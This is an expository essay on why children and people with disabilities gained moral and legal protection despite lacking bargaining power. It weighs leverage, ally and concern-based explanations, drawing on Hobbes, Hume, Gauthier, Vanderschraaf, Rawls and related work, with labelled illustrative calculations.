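# Why children and disabled people gained moral and legal protection without bargaining power

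## What bargaining power is and why children and disabled people test it

Most countries now forbid employers to hire young children, and many also forbid employers, schools and shops to turn people away because of a disability. Parliaments and courts built up these protections over roughly the last two centuries, at some cost to employers, taxpayers and parents. The people they protect had little power to demand them. A child of seven has no vote and no savings to live on during a strike. An adult with a profound intellectual disability may never speak, and cannot threaten or repay anyone.

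That makes the laws hard to reconcile with the common view that groups get the treatment they can fight for or pay for. Nothing guaranteed these protections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, people have routinely denied full moral status to foreigners, racial minorities, women and physically disabled people, and American practice once allowed infants with Down syndrome to die.

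### The terms

Bargaining power, or leverage, is the ability to get terms from others because you can make them worse off by resisting or leaving, or better off by cooperating. It depends on what they could do without you. The only plumber in a small town has plenty of it, and can make rude customers wait longer for repairs. He loses most of it when a second plumber sets up shop, even though his skills haven't changed, because customers can now hire someone else.

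In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell use the term "strategic capacities" for something close to bargaining power, namely a being's ability to contribute to cooperation or disrupt it. A ship's cook has both abilities because he can feed the crew or poison it, while a newborn passenger has neither. Strategic capacities do not always give their holder leverage. A farm labourer can work or refuse to, but he will win few concessions either way if a thousand unemployed men are waiting to replace him. Buchanan and Powell call it a sad fact that exploited groups often cannot make life unpleasant enough for their exploiters to force a change.

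A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right, so that one can wrong it. Someone who slaps a baby wrongs the baby, whatever the parents think, while someone who scratches a parked car wrongs only its owner. Most people who are not philosophers believe that infants and people with cognitive impairments have the same full standing as any other human being, and higher standing than most animals. Philosophers have struggled to find a principle that supports this belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no existing theory fully does. For a historical question, though, how widely people hold the belief matters more than whether anyone has proved it.

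Subject-centred morality bases a being's moral standing on what it is or can suffer, regardless of what it can contribute or threaten. A nurse acts on it when she gives a dying man with no family the same pain relief as she gives a hospital donor. Buchanan and Powell contrast it with a "strategic" conception, on which morality is in effect a rational bargain among those who can harm or benefit one another. They trace this conception from Epicurus through Hobbes to the contemporary philosopher David Gauthier, and point out that it gives severely disabled people no standing at all. Someone with a subject-centred morality can still think that people ought to return favours, as long as those who can't do so keep their moral standing.

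### Causes, reasons and enforcement

Explaining why a group gained protection is different from justifying that protection, and the fact that a law is good is not evidence that the people who passed it had moral motives. In 212 the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to the free men living under Roman rule. Some historians suspect that he wanted to quiet unrest, raise more tax or widen the pool of army recruits. If they are right, the edict was an improvement with a self-interested cause. Buchanan and Powell use it to distinguish improvements that come about through people's moral capacities from improvements that merely happen to be good.

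A historical claim about leverage also differs from mutual advantage theory, the philosophical view that justice consists of the rules self-interested parties would each gain from accepting. In *Justice through Trust*, Silvers and Francis (2005) object to picturing the social contract as a bargaining session because doing so excludes disabled people from justice from the start. They would picture it as building trust instead. Their objection is about what justice is, so someone could accept it fully and still believe that the legislators who wrote disability law were responding to pressure.

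Moral concern and legal rights can also exist without each other. A passer-by who pities a blind beggar and gives him a coin shows concern, but the beggar has no claim to a coin from the next passer-by. If he had a legal right to support, he or someone acting for him could take whoever owed it to court. A limited company can own land and sue for trespass even if nobody feels any moral concern for it. For a long time, poor children and disabled adults usually had concern without rights, and lived on whatever families, parishes and charities chose to give.

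Legal protections are also not always enforced. Buchanan and Powell concede that international institutions enforce human rights law weakly, although domestic courts in a growing number of countries do better. In 2009, almost twenty years after the Americans with Disabilities Act, 19.2% of disabled people in the United States had jobs, against 64.5% of other people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice*. The entry attributes the economic gap largely to exclusion and stigma. Some of it surely comes from impairments that would keep people out of work under any law, so the figures are a poor measure of enforcement alone, but no one could have predicted them from the text of the statute. Spending is a better sign of commitment than a law's wording. Buchanan and Powell argue that the change in attitudes is real partly because many countries spend heavily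 on the legal rights of people with intellectual disabilities, even when budgets are tight.

### An accounting rule

A little bookkeeping helps to keep the possible causes apart. It is a device for exposition, and no legislature has ever done the sum. Suppose that a powerful group protects a weaker one when

R + G + A + W > C

where C is what the protection costs the powerful group. R is the loss it can expect from the weak group's resistance if it gives no protection, that is, the chance of trouble multiplied by the damage. G is what it gains from the weak group's willing cooperation. A is the stake that powerful allies have in the weak group's safety, and W is the weight that the powerful give to the weak group's welfare for its own sake.

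Suppose protecting a weak group costs 10. The group has a 10% chance of inflicting a loss of 80, so R, the expected loss from its resistance, is 8. Its cooperation is worth 4. The total is 12, which exceeds the cost, so the group is protected even if it has no allies and nobody cares about it. Neither amount would have been enough alone. If better policing then halves the chance of successful resistance, R falls to 4 and the total to 8, and the group loses its protection even though nobody's opinion of it has changed.

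R and G are zero for a group that can neither resist nor repay, so allies and concern together must supply more than 10. If protection is worth 50 to the weak group and the powerful count that group's welfare at a tenth of their own, W is 5 and allies must supply the rest. If they count it at a fifth, W is 10 and concern alone is almost enough.

Whether a protection passes depends as much on its cost as on sympathy, so a cheap protection is weak evidence of deep concern. If W is 5, a protection that costs 4 passes and one that costs 10 fails. Disability law has examples of both. A ramp adds little to the price of a new building, while making a nineteenth-century walk-up accessible is difficult and expensive.

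Some motives look like concern for the weak but belong under another heading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several examples. We might treat infants tenderly because children raised without tenderness may mistreat us as adults, which is a delayed form of R. We might support good treatment of people with cognitive impairments because we could become impaired ourselves. The philosopher Lawrence Becker has argued that even a "tough crowd" of selfish bargainers would provide for disability for roughly this reason, since they and the people they love are all vulnerable. This motive for supporting disabled people goes under A, because the person with power is protecting his own stake.

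Parents are the difficult case because a mother usually loves her child for the child's own sake, which makes her motive resemble W. It is cleaner to count attachment to a particular person under A, because it comes from a relationship that strangers do not share, while the reasons that make up moral standing hold for everybody. W then covers concern that would extend to any child, including one whom the powerful will never meet.

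The rule leaves out a good deal. A "powerful group" is many people with opposed interests, so a reform may cost one factory owner money and benefit his competitors. The terms also affect one another, since concern can recruit allies and allies can spread concern. And the passage of a law shows only that the total exceeded the cost. Finding out which terms mattered requires looking at how the protection came about and what happened to it afterwards.

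### What each explanation predicts

On the leverage account, groups gain protection when, and because, they have bargaining power, so protection depends on R and G. On the ally account, powerless groups gain protection because people with power have a stake in them, so A is decisive. On the subject-centred account, which Buchanan and Powell defend, the weak gain protection because enough people come to value them for their own sake, making W large enough to decide the outcome. Each account, if it were the full explanation, would lead us to expect a different historical record in at least four places.

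| | Leverage account | Ally account | Subject-centred account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who campaigns | The group itself | Relatives, and others who stand to gain | Many people with nothing to gain |
| When laws pass | After the group becomes harder to ignore or more useful | After the allies gain power, or their interests change | After moral beliefs change, even if interests stay put |
| Whom the law leaves out | Those who can neither disrupt nor contribute | Those without allies, or whose protection would hurt the allies | Those whom the public does not see as fellow subjects |
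| What happens when costs rise | Protection lasts as long as the group's leverage outweighs the cost | Protection shrinks to what the allies will pay or fight for | People bear some extra cost, up to a point |

The entries on campaigning are the easiest to check but also the easiest to misread. People with a stake in a reform often claim to act purely out of concern for others, because that persuades better. Disinterested reformers often argue that a reform will save taxpayers money for the same reason. Public speeches are therefore weaker evidence of motive than what the speakers stood to gain or lose.

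Rising costs provide a sharper test, but the results are harder to interpret than they first appear. Buchanan and Powell, who defend the role of sincere concern for the weak, describe inclusive morality as a luxury good, likely to be widespread and stable only in highly favourable conditions. They expect its gains to erode if harsh conditions return. A protection that collapses in a famine or a war is thus compatible with all three accounts. The order in which groups lose protection is more informative. If people without families or votes lose it while equally costly groups with good connections keep it, concern probably mattered less than its defenders believe.

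### Degrees of powerlessness

"Children and disabled people" covers groups with very different amounts of leverage, and they do not all test the leverage account equally hard. (Powerlessness here means a lack of leverage and has no bearing on anyone's worth.)

Among children and disabled people, adults with physical or sensory disabilities have the most bargaining power. They can vote, organise, sue and block a street. Most can also work, and several philosophers have argued that even a theory of justice built on reciprocity can include most of them if it defines reciprocity broadly. Their contribution is limited in large part by how other people have built workplaces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a circle that Martha Nussbaum has pointed out, in which a society that assumes disabled people are unproductive is likely to deny them the provisions that would let them produce.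 Their weak bargaining power can therefore result from the treatment it appears to explain. They still have enough of it that it may explain the laws they win.

Working children have less bargaining power. They cannot vote, and adults can usually overrule them, often for their own good. A child in a mill produces cloth, but the mill owner already gets that cloth without conceding anything, and a ban on child labour gives it up. Under the accounting rule, the lost output counts as part of the cost of the ban. Unlike the other groups here, most children will become voters, workers and soldiers, so a ruler who thinks ahead may want them healthy and well disposed. This gives children little leverage, because they cannot bargain with it today and the employer who profits now is seldom the person who will face the resentful adult in fifteen years. But it does give the state, and perhaps the future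 employer, a reason to act as an ally.

People with profound intellectual disabilities from birth have no leverage and no prospect of gaining any. McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, describes the most severely impaired as lacking self-consciousness and almost entirely unresponsive to their surroundings and to other people. McMahan thinks the usual arguments for compensating people for natural disadvantages may not apply to them. Others with severe impairments respond warmly to their carers but could not follow an election. Nussbaum would have surrogates vote on their behalf, though David Wasserman and McMahan doubt that a surrogate could meaningfully do so for those with the most severe impairments. Either way, someone else would cast the vote, so the disabled person would still depend on an ally.

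Self-insurance is also a weaker motive here. A legislator may go blind next year or develop dementia, but he cannot come to have been born with an impairment, though he may have a child or sister who was. If he votes to protect this group, R and G are close to zero, so the leverage account can explain almost nothing about his vote. This makes the group the hardest test. Choosing between the other two accounts is more difficult, because most people with profound disabilities have parents, and parents vote, petition and write to newspapers. People whose families have died or given them up provide better evidence for that choice.

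## The view that protection follows power

The leverage account explains almost nothing about the protection of people with profound intellectual disabilities, but that is not a good reason to dismiss it. Several major philosophers reasoned similarly and accepted the consequences for people without power. Economists have used similar reasoning to explain why working men got the vote.

### Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier on those who cannot bargain

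In Part II of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) derives political authority from agreement. People who fear one another covenant to obey a sovereign, and justice means keeping covenants. In chapter 26 he writes that there is no law over "naturall fooles, children, or mad-men", any more than over animals, because they never had the power to make a covenant or to understand its consequences. The passage is mainly about duties, so a toddler who eats a neighbour's apples breaks no law. But if justice means keeping covenants, nobody owes the toddler justice on his own account either, though the sovereign may still order people to leave him alone.

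In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes considers an infant born where there is no government. Its mother may feed it or abandon it, and if a stranger picks it up and feeds it, the infant owes the stranger obedience. He bases this duty on a promise that we are to suppose the infant has made to whoever has the power "to save or destroy him". The promise gets the infant nothing that its keeper had not already decided to give. In chapter 30, Hobbes treats child-rearing as something like an investment, arguing that nobody would have a reason to want children or take trouble over them if grown children did no more for their parents than for anyone else.

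Hobbes still recommends, in the same chapter, that the law provide for those who through unavoidable accident "become unable to maintain themselves by their labour". Although he is best known for explaining politics by fear, his reason for protecting these people, whom nobody fears, is that it would be uncharitable to leave them to the uncertainty of private charity. The word "become" may matter, because it fits a mason who loses a hand better than a child born unable to work. A sovereign has an obvious interest in insuring his masons, though Hobbes does not give that as his reason.

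In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a rational species living among us that is too weak in body and mind to resist us, however badly we treat it. The "laws of humanity" would oblige us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain us, and they would have no rights or property. They would have to hand over anything we wanted, and only our compassion could stop us from demanding it. Hume thinks that rules of justice exist because they are useful to the people who keep them, and a rule that restrained us towards creatures who could never retaliate would be of no use to us.

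He then looks for real cases, of which animals are the obvious one. Europeans, he says, were so much stronger than the American Indians that they imagined themselves to be in the same position over them as humans are over animals, and threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". This example counts against the hope that gentle usage will survive where justice lapses. Women do better in Hume's account. Men acting together are strong enough to deny them all property, and in many nations do so, but women can usually "break the confederacy" by winning over individual men.

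Hume does not apply the example to children or disabled people, who differ from his creatures in two important ways. Most children grow up, and both groups live in the families of the strong, whereas the creatures are a separate species with no relatives among us.

Hume also explains moral progress without any growth in compassion. Rules of justice begin within a family because the family needs them. They extend to the larger society when several families unite, and extend again when separate societies begin to trade, as people discover how useful it is to deal with one another. If Hume is right, we should expect rights to widen as commerce does, and their widening is little evidence of how much people care about each other.

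The most developed modern version of this view is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As Cook (2015) explains in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, Gauthier argues that everyone wants to satisfy their own preferences and does better by cooperating than by grabbing what they can, so it is rational to accept limits on one's conduct provided that others do too. Bargainers would choose terms that minimize the largest concession anyone makes, relative to what that person stood to gain. Gauthier also bars them from bargaining with anything they gained by preying on one another. This rule protects weak bargainers from strong ones, but it does little for people with whom nobody has reason to bargain.

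Gauthier accepted that people disabled from birth fall outside a morality of mutual benefit if they cannot add to what others produce, because a self-interested person gains nothing by agreeing on rules with them. He argued that where the theory conflicts with our convictions, the convictions may be at fault. Cook does not share this view, but remarks that societies' actual neglect of the poor and the severely disabled may vindicate Gauthier's honesty.

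If such theories exclude infants, it is because the other parties would have no reason to include them. Infants cannot consent to a contract, but Eggers's *A challenge to contractarianism* points out that the agreement in modern theories such as Gauthier's is purely hypothetical, so inability to consent does not by itself exclude anyone.

Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, illustrates how bargaining strength shapes the terms of an agreement. Marty and Mary will receive $100 if they can agree how to divide it, and nothing if they cannot. Marty is desperate for money and Mary hardly cares, so she can hold out for $75. A third person whose consent they did not need would get nothing. John Rawls, as Stark reports, refused to call this sort of outcome just, denying that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice. But one can agree with Rawls about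 justice and still expect most real settlements to favor the party with more bargaining power.

### Why a threat can produce a right

In the nineteenth century, rich minorities in several European countries gave the vote to poorer men, who could then vote to tax the rich. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain this in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* as a response to the threat of revolution. Their model is the best account of how bargaining power turns into legal rights.

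A rich elite controls the government. The poor majority has no vote but could overthrow the elite if enough people rose at once. In most years they cannot coordinate, so they pose no real threat. When a war, a slump or a bad harvest brings crowds into the streets, the threat is briefly real. The elite can repress the crowds, pay them or share power with them. Repression is sometimes too costly or too risky, and the elite would rather pay than give up control of the state. But once the crowds have gone home, the elite has no reason to keep paying. The crowds know this, so they do not believe a promise of future payments.

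An invented example shows how much the disbelief matters. Suppose a revolt would be worth 30 to the poor, after subtracting the damage, and the elite can afford to pay them 5 a year. If people value a payment due next year at 90% of one made today, 5 a year forever is worth 50, which is more than enough to prevent a revolt. But suppose the elite pays only when a crisis frightens it, which happens on average one year in ten. Then the payments are worth only 9.5, and the poor do better to revolt while they can. The promise would satisfy them only if crises came in more than 55% of years, because then the threat of revolt would return often enough to enforce it.

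The vote solves the problem because it changes who decides. Once poor men are a majority of voters, they can set taxes and spending themselves, even in years when there is no threat of revolution, and the elite cannot easily take the vote back. The elite agrees because it would lose still more in a revolution.

An odd implication of the model is that people who pose a constant threat may get money instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why imperial Germany, which had an unusually strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy. In Britain, Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the Reform Act of 1832, said openly that he was reforming to prevent revolution.

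Other cases fit less well. In the early United States, many states dropped their property qualifications for voting without facing any serious revolt. The men in power there seem to have wanted soldiers, settlers and political support in return for the vote. The excluded still had leverage, but it came from what they could offer rather than from a threat of revolt. Women won the vote in many countries after the world wars, and there are several plausible explanations for this.

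Children and people with profound disabilities need a binding commitment more than anyone, because they cannot renew a threat when the powerful break a promise. But in the model, the powerful make binding commitments only because someone has threatened them, which leaves these groups little hope of getting one.

### Slavery and the question of what came first

Enslaved people had even fewer legal rights than poor workers, and the history of abolition gives the leverage account a good deal of support. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, freed themselves by revolution. France first abolished slavery while trying to keep control of that colony. Rulers in Russia, Prussia and Austria ended serfdom partly because they thought it weakened their armies, and Spain found slavery in Cuba a military liability during a war for independence there. In the United States, slavery ended first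 in the states where it was least profitable. The Civil War then gave the North military reasons to free the people enslaved in the South.

The same reasoning extends beyond votes and slavery. A powerful group is more likely to exclude a weak one when it can profit from exploiting it, when inclusion would mean giving up a lot, and when its values favour exclusion. Inclusion becomes more likely when the weak group can resist or has useful allies, when foreign states apply pressure, and when values favour inclusion. These seven factors closely match the terms in the accounting rule. Profitable exploitation and large losses from inclusion both raise C. Resistance is R, allies and most foreign pressure belong under A, and values are part of W.

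Nearly everybody now believes that slavery is evil, but on the leverage account this belief mostly spread after abolition. Once slavery has gone, nobody earns a living from it or needs to defend it. Politicians who want the votes of freed people have to speak of them with respect, and children grow up under the new law and find it natural. A historian who sees inclusive laws alongside inclusive values may therefore wrongly conclude that the values produced the laws.

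This probably happened in many places, but it cannot explain every case. In Britain a mass movement of civilians campaigned against the slave trade and then against slavery. Most of them stood to gain nothing, and their convictions clearly came before the law. But they won when investors in slavery were too weak to stop them, and British planters later supported the campaign against the foreign slave trade because it hurt their competitors. Concern seems to have been a real cause, though it seldom overcame a large economic interest by itself.

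The evidence also has a serious gap for this question, because nearly all the groups it covers could fight or work. Enslaved people rebelled, and factory workers went on strike. The theory does well on these groups, but it has not yet been tested on people without leverage. A model with only two self-interested groups also leaves little room for outsiders who act on the weak group's behalf.

### Can self-interest protect people who contribute nothing?

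Mutual advantage theory is the philosophers' counterpart of the leverage account. A standard criticism, called the vulnerability objection, is that under this theory people who contribute nothing have no claim of justice to a share. Most of us think a theory that allows someone to starve because he is ill is wrong about what justice is.

In *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Eriksson (2022) is careful about who counts as vulnerable, since almost everyone can contribute something. If protection follows power, the objection to including vulnerable people is that they contribute less than they need to receive, which leaves everyone else with less. The objection also applies to threats. If someone could do very little damage even when he tried, others gain nothing by offering him benefits in return for good behaviour.

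The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf tries to answer the objection in *Strategic Justice* (2019) without assuming that anyone is kind. As Eriksson describes his model, members of a community meet repeatedly in pairs, with changing partners and no fixed end. In each round a member is a provider, an active recipient or an inactive recipient, and chance assigns the roles. The provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer. An active recipient can refuse the offer, which destroys the good for both of them. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so for that round he is in the position of Hume's creatures.

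The numbers here are again only illustrative. Suppose half a meal is worth about 0.71 of a whole one (the square root of a half), because the first mouthfuls matter most to a hungry person. In ten rounds, a typical member is a provider five times, an active recipient three times and inactive twice.

| Rule that providers follow | Value to a typical member over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 5.0 |
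| Share half with active recipients only | 6.2 |
| Share half with everyone | 7.1 |

Vanderschraaf's own model puts universal sharing on top as well. Everybody is sometimes inactive, so everybody gains from a rule that feeds inactive people.

A selfish provider would still like to cheat an inactive partner, who cannot punish him, so other people punish him instead. Members count as innocent until they offer an innocent person less than half, and as guilty from then on. Providers give half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept an innocent provider's offer and refuse a guilty provider's, even if it is generous. In the example, a man who keeps a whole meal from an inactive partner gains 0.29 once. After that he gets nothing as a recipient, and as a provider he eats only when his partner is inactive, because active partners spoil the meal. Ten rounds are then worth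 2 to him instead of 7.1. Vanderschraaf argues that people could settle on these strategies as an equilibrium, a pattern from which nobody gains by departing alone.

People also do not need to be equally productive. Vanderschraaf considers a woman who gets an unusually bad deal from sharing because her partner is inactive every time she provides. She still gains from the universal rule if she is inactive more than 29.29% of the time. This threshold follows from the half-meal assumption. If she is always either providing or inactive, universal sharing brings her 0.71 in every round. Without it, she gets a whole meal, worth 1, when she provides and nothing when she doesn't, so she is better off sharing unless she provides in more than about 71% of rounds.

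This gives selfish people a reason to look after the sick, the injured and most children, even though none of them is producing anything at the time. A rule can therefore protect someone who has no bargaining power when they need help, as long as other people see who breaks the rule and will deal with that person later.

The difficulty comes with people who are inactive all their lives. Eriksson asks why providers would not adopt a rule of sharing with everyone except them. Under the universal rule, a provider loses 0.29 each time she meets such a person, and no later round makes up the loss. Everyone who ever provides would do better under the narrower rule. The community could enforce it equally well through punishment, and would only have to stop treating a refusal to share with permanently inactive people as an offence. Egoists can sustain almost any behaviour with suitable punishments,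 so showing that they could sustain universal sharing does not show that they would choose it.

Eriksson concludes that Vanderschraaf has quietly added the moral premise that people must contribute only if they can. She notes that he makes much the same criticism of Gauthier, who he thinks built property rights into a bargain that was supposed to produce them.

Defenders of *Strategic Justice* do not claim that it makes protection of the vulnerable certain. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates three objections that critics often treat as one. The first is that a mutual advantage theory cannot protect the vulnerable, and a single working model like Vanderschraaf's is enough to refute this objection. The second is that the theory does not guarantee protection. The paper accepts this, and holds that mutual advantage theorists must argue that a guarantee is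 too much to ask of a theory of justice. The third is that protection is improbable, and the paper calls for research into the conditions that make it more or less likely.

The last complaint matters most to a historian, because a model may show that self-interested people could have written laws for people with profound disabilities without giving any reason to think they did.

Eriksson offers a way for self-interest to explain protection that it does not justify. She suggests that humans may have evolved a general tendency to share because sharing was beneficial on the whole, and that this tendency also covered sick or injured people who would never recover because identifying them was not worth the effort. This is plausible for small bands of foragers but less convincing for a modern state, which pays doctors and officials to decide who is permanently unable to work and then gives many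 of those people more instead of less.

### Exceptions, hidden power or charity

A defender of the leverage account can concede that children and severely disabled people are exceptions. Few claims about history hold without any, and "most groups got what they could bargain for" may still be true. But the exception is large, because it covers everyone for the years of their childhood. The account would also predict nothing about groups without leverage, and those cases matter most to someone who wants to know what will happen to a group that has lost it.

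He can argue instead that these people had more power than they seemed to. This is plausible for many of them, since most children will one day work and many disabled people can. Eriksson gives the example of Stephen Hawking, who was severely disabled and contributed a great deal to physics. But if self-interest is the only motive, others will pay for ramps or rehabilitation only where the extra output exceeds the cost to them, and for some people it never will.

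The view that protection follows power starts to lose its content if we keep looking for hidden forms of power. Philosophers have proposed that disabled people contribute by trusting others, by refraining from crime or by loving those who care for them. Eriksson doubts that selfish people would find this trust worth what they would have to give in return, and a person who is unable to do harm can't offer to refrain from it. She also points out that an appeal to love would leave some people out, because not everyone is lovable and not everyone has someone to love. If anything that moves the powerful to help counts as leverage, including their own affection, then no case of protection could ever be evidence against the view. To test it, we have to be able to identify leverage before we know who gained protection.

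The remaining option, Hume's, is the most consistent. Protection for the powerless is gentle usage, and the powerful can end it when they like. Hume thought that even among equals the rules of property give way in a shipwreck or a starving city, so he could hardly have expected kindness to hold up better. On this view, protections for people without leverage should cost little and be among the first to go when money is short. Many of these protections are now legal rights that people can enforce in court, and some are expensive, which counts against the view. But a parliament can repeal a right as well as grant it, and a man who has never spoken can't strike to get it back, as workers can, so he must rely on others to object for him.

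In a proposal that Cook discusses, Christopher Morris supposes that most people care about children and severely disabled people and refuse to cooperate with anyone who denies them moral standing. Even a completely selfish shopkeeper then has a reason to treat a disabled child decently, because he will lose customers if he doesn't. Cook objects that such an agreement no longer rests on self-interest alone. The shopkeeper responds to his customers' power, but they use it for the child only because they care what happens to her.

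## The view that the weak are protected through powerful allies

According to the ally account, powerless people usually gain protection through someone else's leverage, as the disabled child in the shop does through the shopkeeper's customers. Those customers care about any child in that position, but the account would work just as well if they cared about this child only because they were relatives.

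An ally needs both a stake in the weak person's welfare and the power to act on it, and people often have one without the other. Mothers in Britain before 1918 could have an enormous stake in their children's welfare, but they could not vote in parliamentary elections. A finance minister has power but little stake in the welfare of any particular orphan. Allies also differ in how many people they want to protect and in what kind of protection would satisfy them.

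### Parents and carers

Love for their own children is the most common reason powerful people have to protect the weak, and probably the strongest, but it does not automatically lead them to support a law. A rich father can hire a tutor for his blind daughter without helping other blind children. He has a reason to want a law when she needs something he can't buy for her alone, such as a bus network she can use or employers who will interview her. Poorer parents have reason to want a law sooner, because they can't afford the tutor either. Some parents of disabled children have gone to court to get them into school.

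Parents can also want something different from what their child wants. *Justice through trust* reports that Nussbaum doubts a trustee could bargain fairly for someone who cannot speak for herself, because the trustee has his own interests in the bargain. Silvers and Francis agree that this fear is fundamental. Without an independent way of knowing what the disabled person's interests are, nobody can tell whether the trustee has betrayed those interests. A father who asks for a locked ward near his home may sincerely believe this is best for his son.

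Carers need time, money and sleep for themselves. The philosopher Eva Kittay has pointed out that a society which treats disabled people as an underclass may push their family carers into it too. Carers therefore have a selfish reason to want a school place or a pension for the person they look after. But what relieves the carer may not be good for that person, since a remote, understaffed institution frees as much of the carer's day as a good local school.

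Carers also have much less leverage than their stake would suggest. Dustmen can threaten to strike, but a council knows that a mother will get up at night for her child whatever it pays her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes the philosopher Susan Dimock's related worry that if people bring their concern for others into a bargain, the other parties can exploit it. Dimock thinks this is a particular danger for women, because most cultures train them from childhood to put other people's well-being first. The person who loves the child most may therefore be a weak ally until she joins with other carers or finds a politician who needs their votes.

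### Children as an investment

A state that taxes and conscripts its citizens has an interest in children its officials have never met. Suppose spending 10,000 on an eight-year-old's health and schooling will bring in an extra 1,000 a year in tax for forty years, starting when she is eighteen. If the treasury borrows at 5%, the future tax is worth about 11,100 today, so the spending pays for itself. At 6%, the tax is worth only about 8,900, so the spending makes a loss, even though the child's needs are the same.

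Private employers can rarely make this investment, because a worker they have educated can leave for a rival. The state can tax her wherever she works, unless she emigrates. (Trade unions had a different economic stake in child-labour laws, which keep cheap competitors out of adult jobs.) But if a disability halves the expected return, the spending loses money at both interest rates. A treasury may still train a disabled child if that makes her cheaper to look after as an adult. It has no financial reason to make life pleasant for someone whose care will cost the same either way.

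Stark (2007), in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, finds a similar dividing line in the work of John Rawls, who assumes that all citizens are "fully cooperating" members of society over a complete life. As Stark reads him, this includes ordinary children and retired people, who will cooperate one day or have already done so, but excludes people with disabilities so severe that they could not take part even in a society committed to accommodating them.

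### Insurance, and where it stops

Insurance can protect people whom an investor would give up on. Becker's selfish "tough crowd" would provide for disability in case they became disabled themselves.

Suppose that a thousand workers will each earn 100 next year unless an accident disables them, in which case they will have 4, from charity. The chance of an accident is 5%. As with the shared meals, the value of an income is its square root, so 100 is worth 10 to a worker and 4 is worth 2. Without insurance, a worker's expected value is 9.6. If everyone pays 4.8 into a fund that gives 96 to each of the fifty people who have accidents, everyone ends up with 95.2, injured or not, which is worth about 9.76. A completely selfish worker prefers this. He would pay up to 7.84 for the same cover, which leaves the fund about 3 per head to cover the costs of doctors, clerks and fraud.

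The fifty injured workers have no leverage after their accidents. The fund supports them because everyone wanted the cover before anyone knew who would need it.

The argument depends on a dislike of risk, which is built into the square root. Silvers and Francis make the same point about bargains in general. People who don't know whether they will be strong or weak will forbid the strong to exploit the weak only if they are cautious. People willing to gamble might allow exploitation, hoping to be among the strong.

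The argument also depends on ignorance. In mutual insurance, as *Genetics, Insurance, and Social Justice* defines it, each person pays according to the best estimate of the risk he brings to the pool. For the invented workers, that gives these prices:

| Chance of becoming disabled | Fair premium | Most the worker would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | 1.59 |
| 5% | 4.80 | 7.84 |
| 50% | 48.00 | 64.00 |
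| 100% | 96.00 | 96.00 |

In the last row there is nothing left to insure. The premium equals the payout, and a man with an income of 4 couldn't pay the premium anyway.

The pool can break up long before anyone's risk reaches 100%. If half the workers have a 1% chance of an accident and the other half 9%, the average is still 5% and a common premium would still be 4.8. But the safer half is willing to pay at most 1.59, so they will leave if they learn their risk and the law lets them. The premium for the riskier half then rises to 8.64.

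A state can make social insurance compulsory to keep lower-risk workers in the scheme, but the cover alone no longer gives them a selfish reason to accept it. The economist Sugden argues that a market economy will benefit citizens in general only if social insurance partly compensates them for bad luck. A lower-risk worker who does well out of markets might therefore pay his contribution to keep other people willing to accept markets. But he has this reason to buy someone's consent only if that person could make trouble.

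Cai (2018) explains in *Reciprocity and the Case of Disability in Contractarian Theories of Justice* that Brian Barry set much the same limit on self-interested risk sharing. Barry acknowledged that mutual aid cannot cover "chronic bad risks", who are in the same position as the permanently inactive people in Vanderschraaf's model. Someone born with a profound disability could never have insured against it, because her risk was already 100% by the time she could have joined the pool.

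The parents of a disabled child could have bought insurance against the cost of her care before she was born. Suppose one birth in 200 produces a child who will need lifelong care costing 2,000, or twenty years of a worker's income. The fair premium is 10 per birth, and most couples would gladly pay it to avoid ruin. But the couple, or the voters in their place, decide what the policy covers. If they care only about their own finances, they will choose cover for the cheapest bed in a distant institution, because it protects them just as well and costs less. They would pay for better care only out of love for a child they have not yet met. People who are past having children and couples with a reassuring prenatal test have little reason to join.

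Cai suggests another way that insurance could come to protect people who never paid into it. Rawls relied on a norm of reciprocity, people's tendency to "answer in kind", to keep a just society stable. Cai argues that this norm can change, and that living with risk-sharing institutions may foster a more generous one that includes people who will never repay. If so, selfish people could set up a fund for themselves, and their successors could come to think it wrong to turn anyone away. The allies' self-interest would then have produced moral concern, and their successors would protect the weak out of that concern rather than to insure themselves.

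### Choosing without knowing who you are

Rawls imagines parties who choose principles of justice in an "original position", where they don't know their sex, wealth or talents. This could give everyone a reason to protect the weak, since anyone might turn out to be one of them. He argues that the parties would choose the "difference principle", which allows inequalities of income and wealth only where they benefit the worst off. But he lets the parties know that they represent fully cooperating citizens, so none of them has to worry about being too disabled to contribute.

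Stark would keep that assumption when the parties choose basic principles and drop it at the next stage, when they write a constitution. They would then have to imagine that they might be unable to contribute. They would set a guaranteed minimum of food, shelter, transport and so on as high as they could without the taxes to pay for it damaging the economy so much that the poorest workers became worse off. This limit also addresses the economist Kenneth Arrow's fear that a rule of always favouring the worst off could impoverish everyone else to pay for treatments that barely kept a few people alive.

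*Minimal mutual advantage* (2015) revises Rawls's original position. It accepts that mutual advantage, as usually understood, brings the parties together, and that some people cannot meet a standard of productive contribution. It substitutes a more modest idea of advantage, inspired by Hobbes, which makes able and disabled parties indistinguishable in the original position. Hobbes suits this purpose because his people submit to a sovereign above all to be safe from one another, and a person needs safety whether or not she can work.

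But a person can need peace without being able to offer it in return. Hobbes thought everyone had a reason to make peace with everyone else because even the weakest man could kill the strongest, by trickery or with help. Someone who cannot move or form a plan poses no such threat. The strong lose nothing by leaving her out of the agreement, and in Rawls's original position they overlook this only because they don't know that they are strong.

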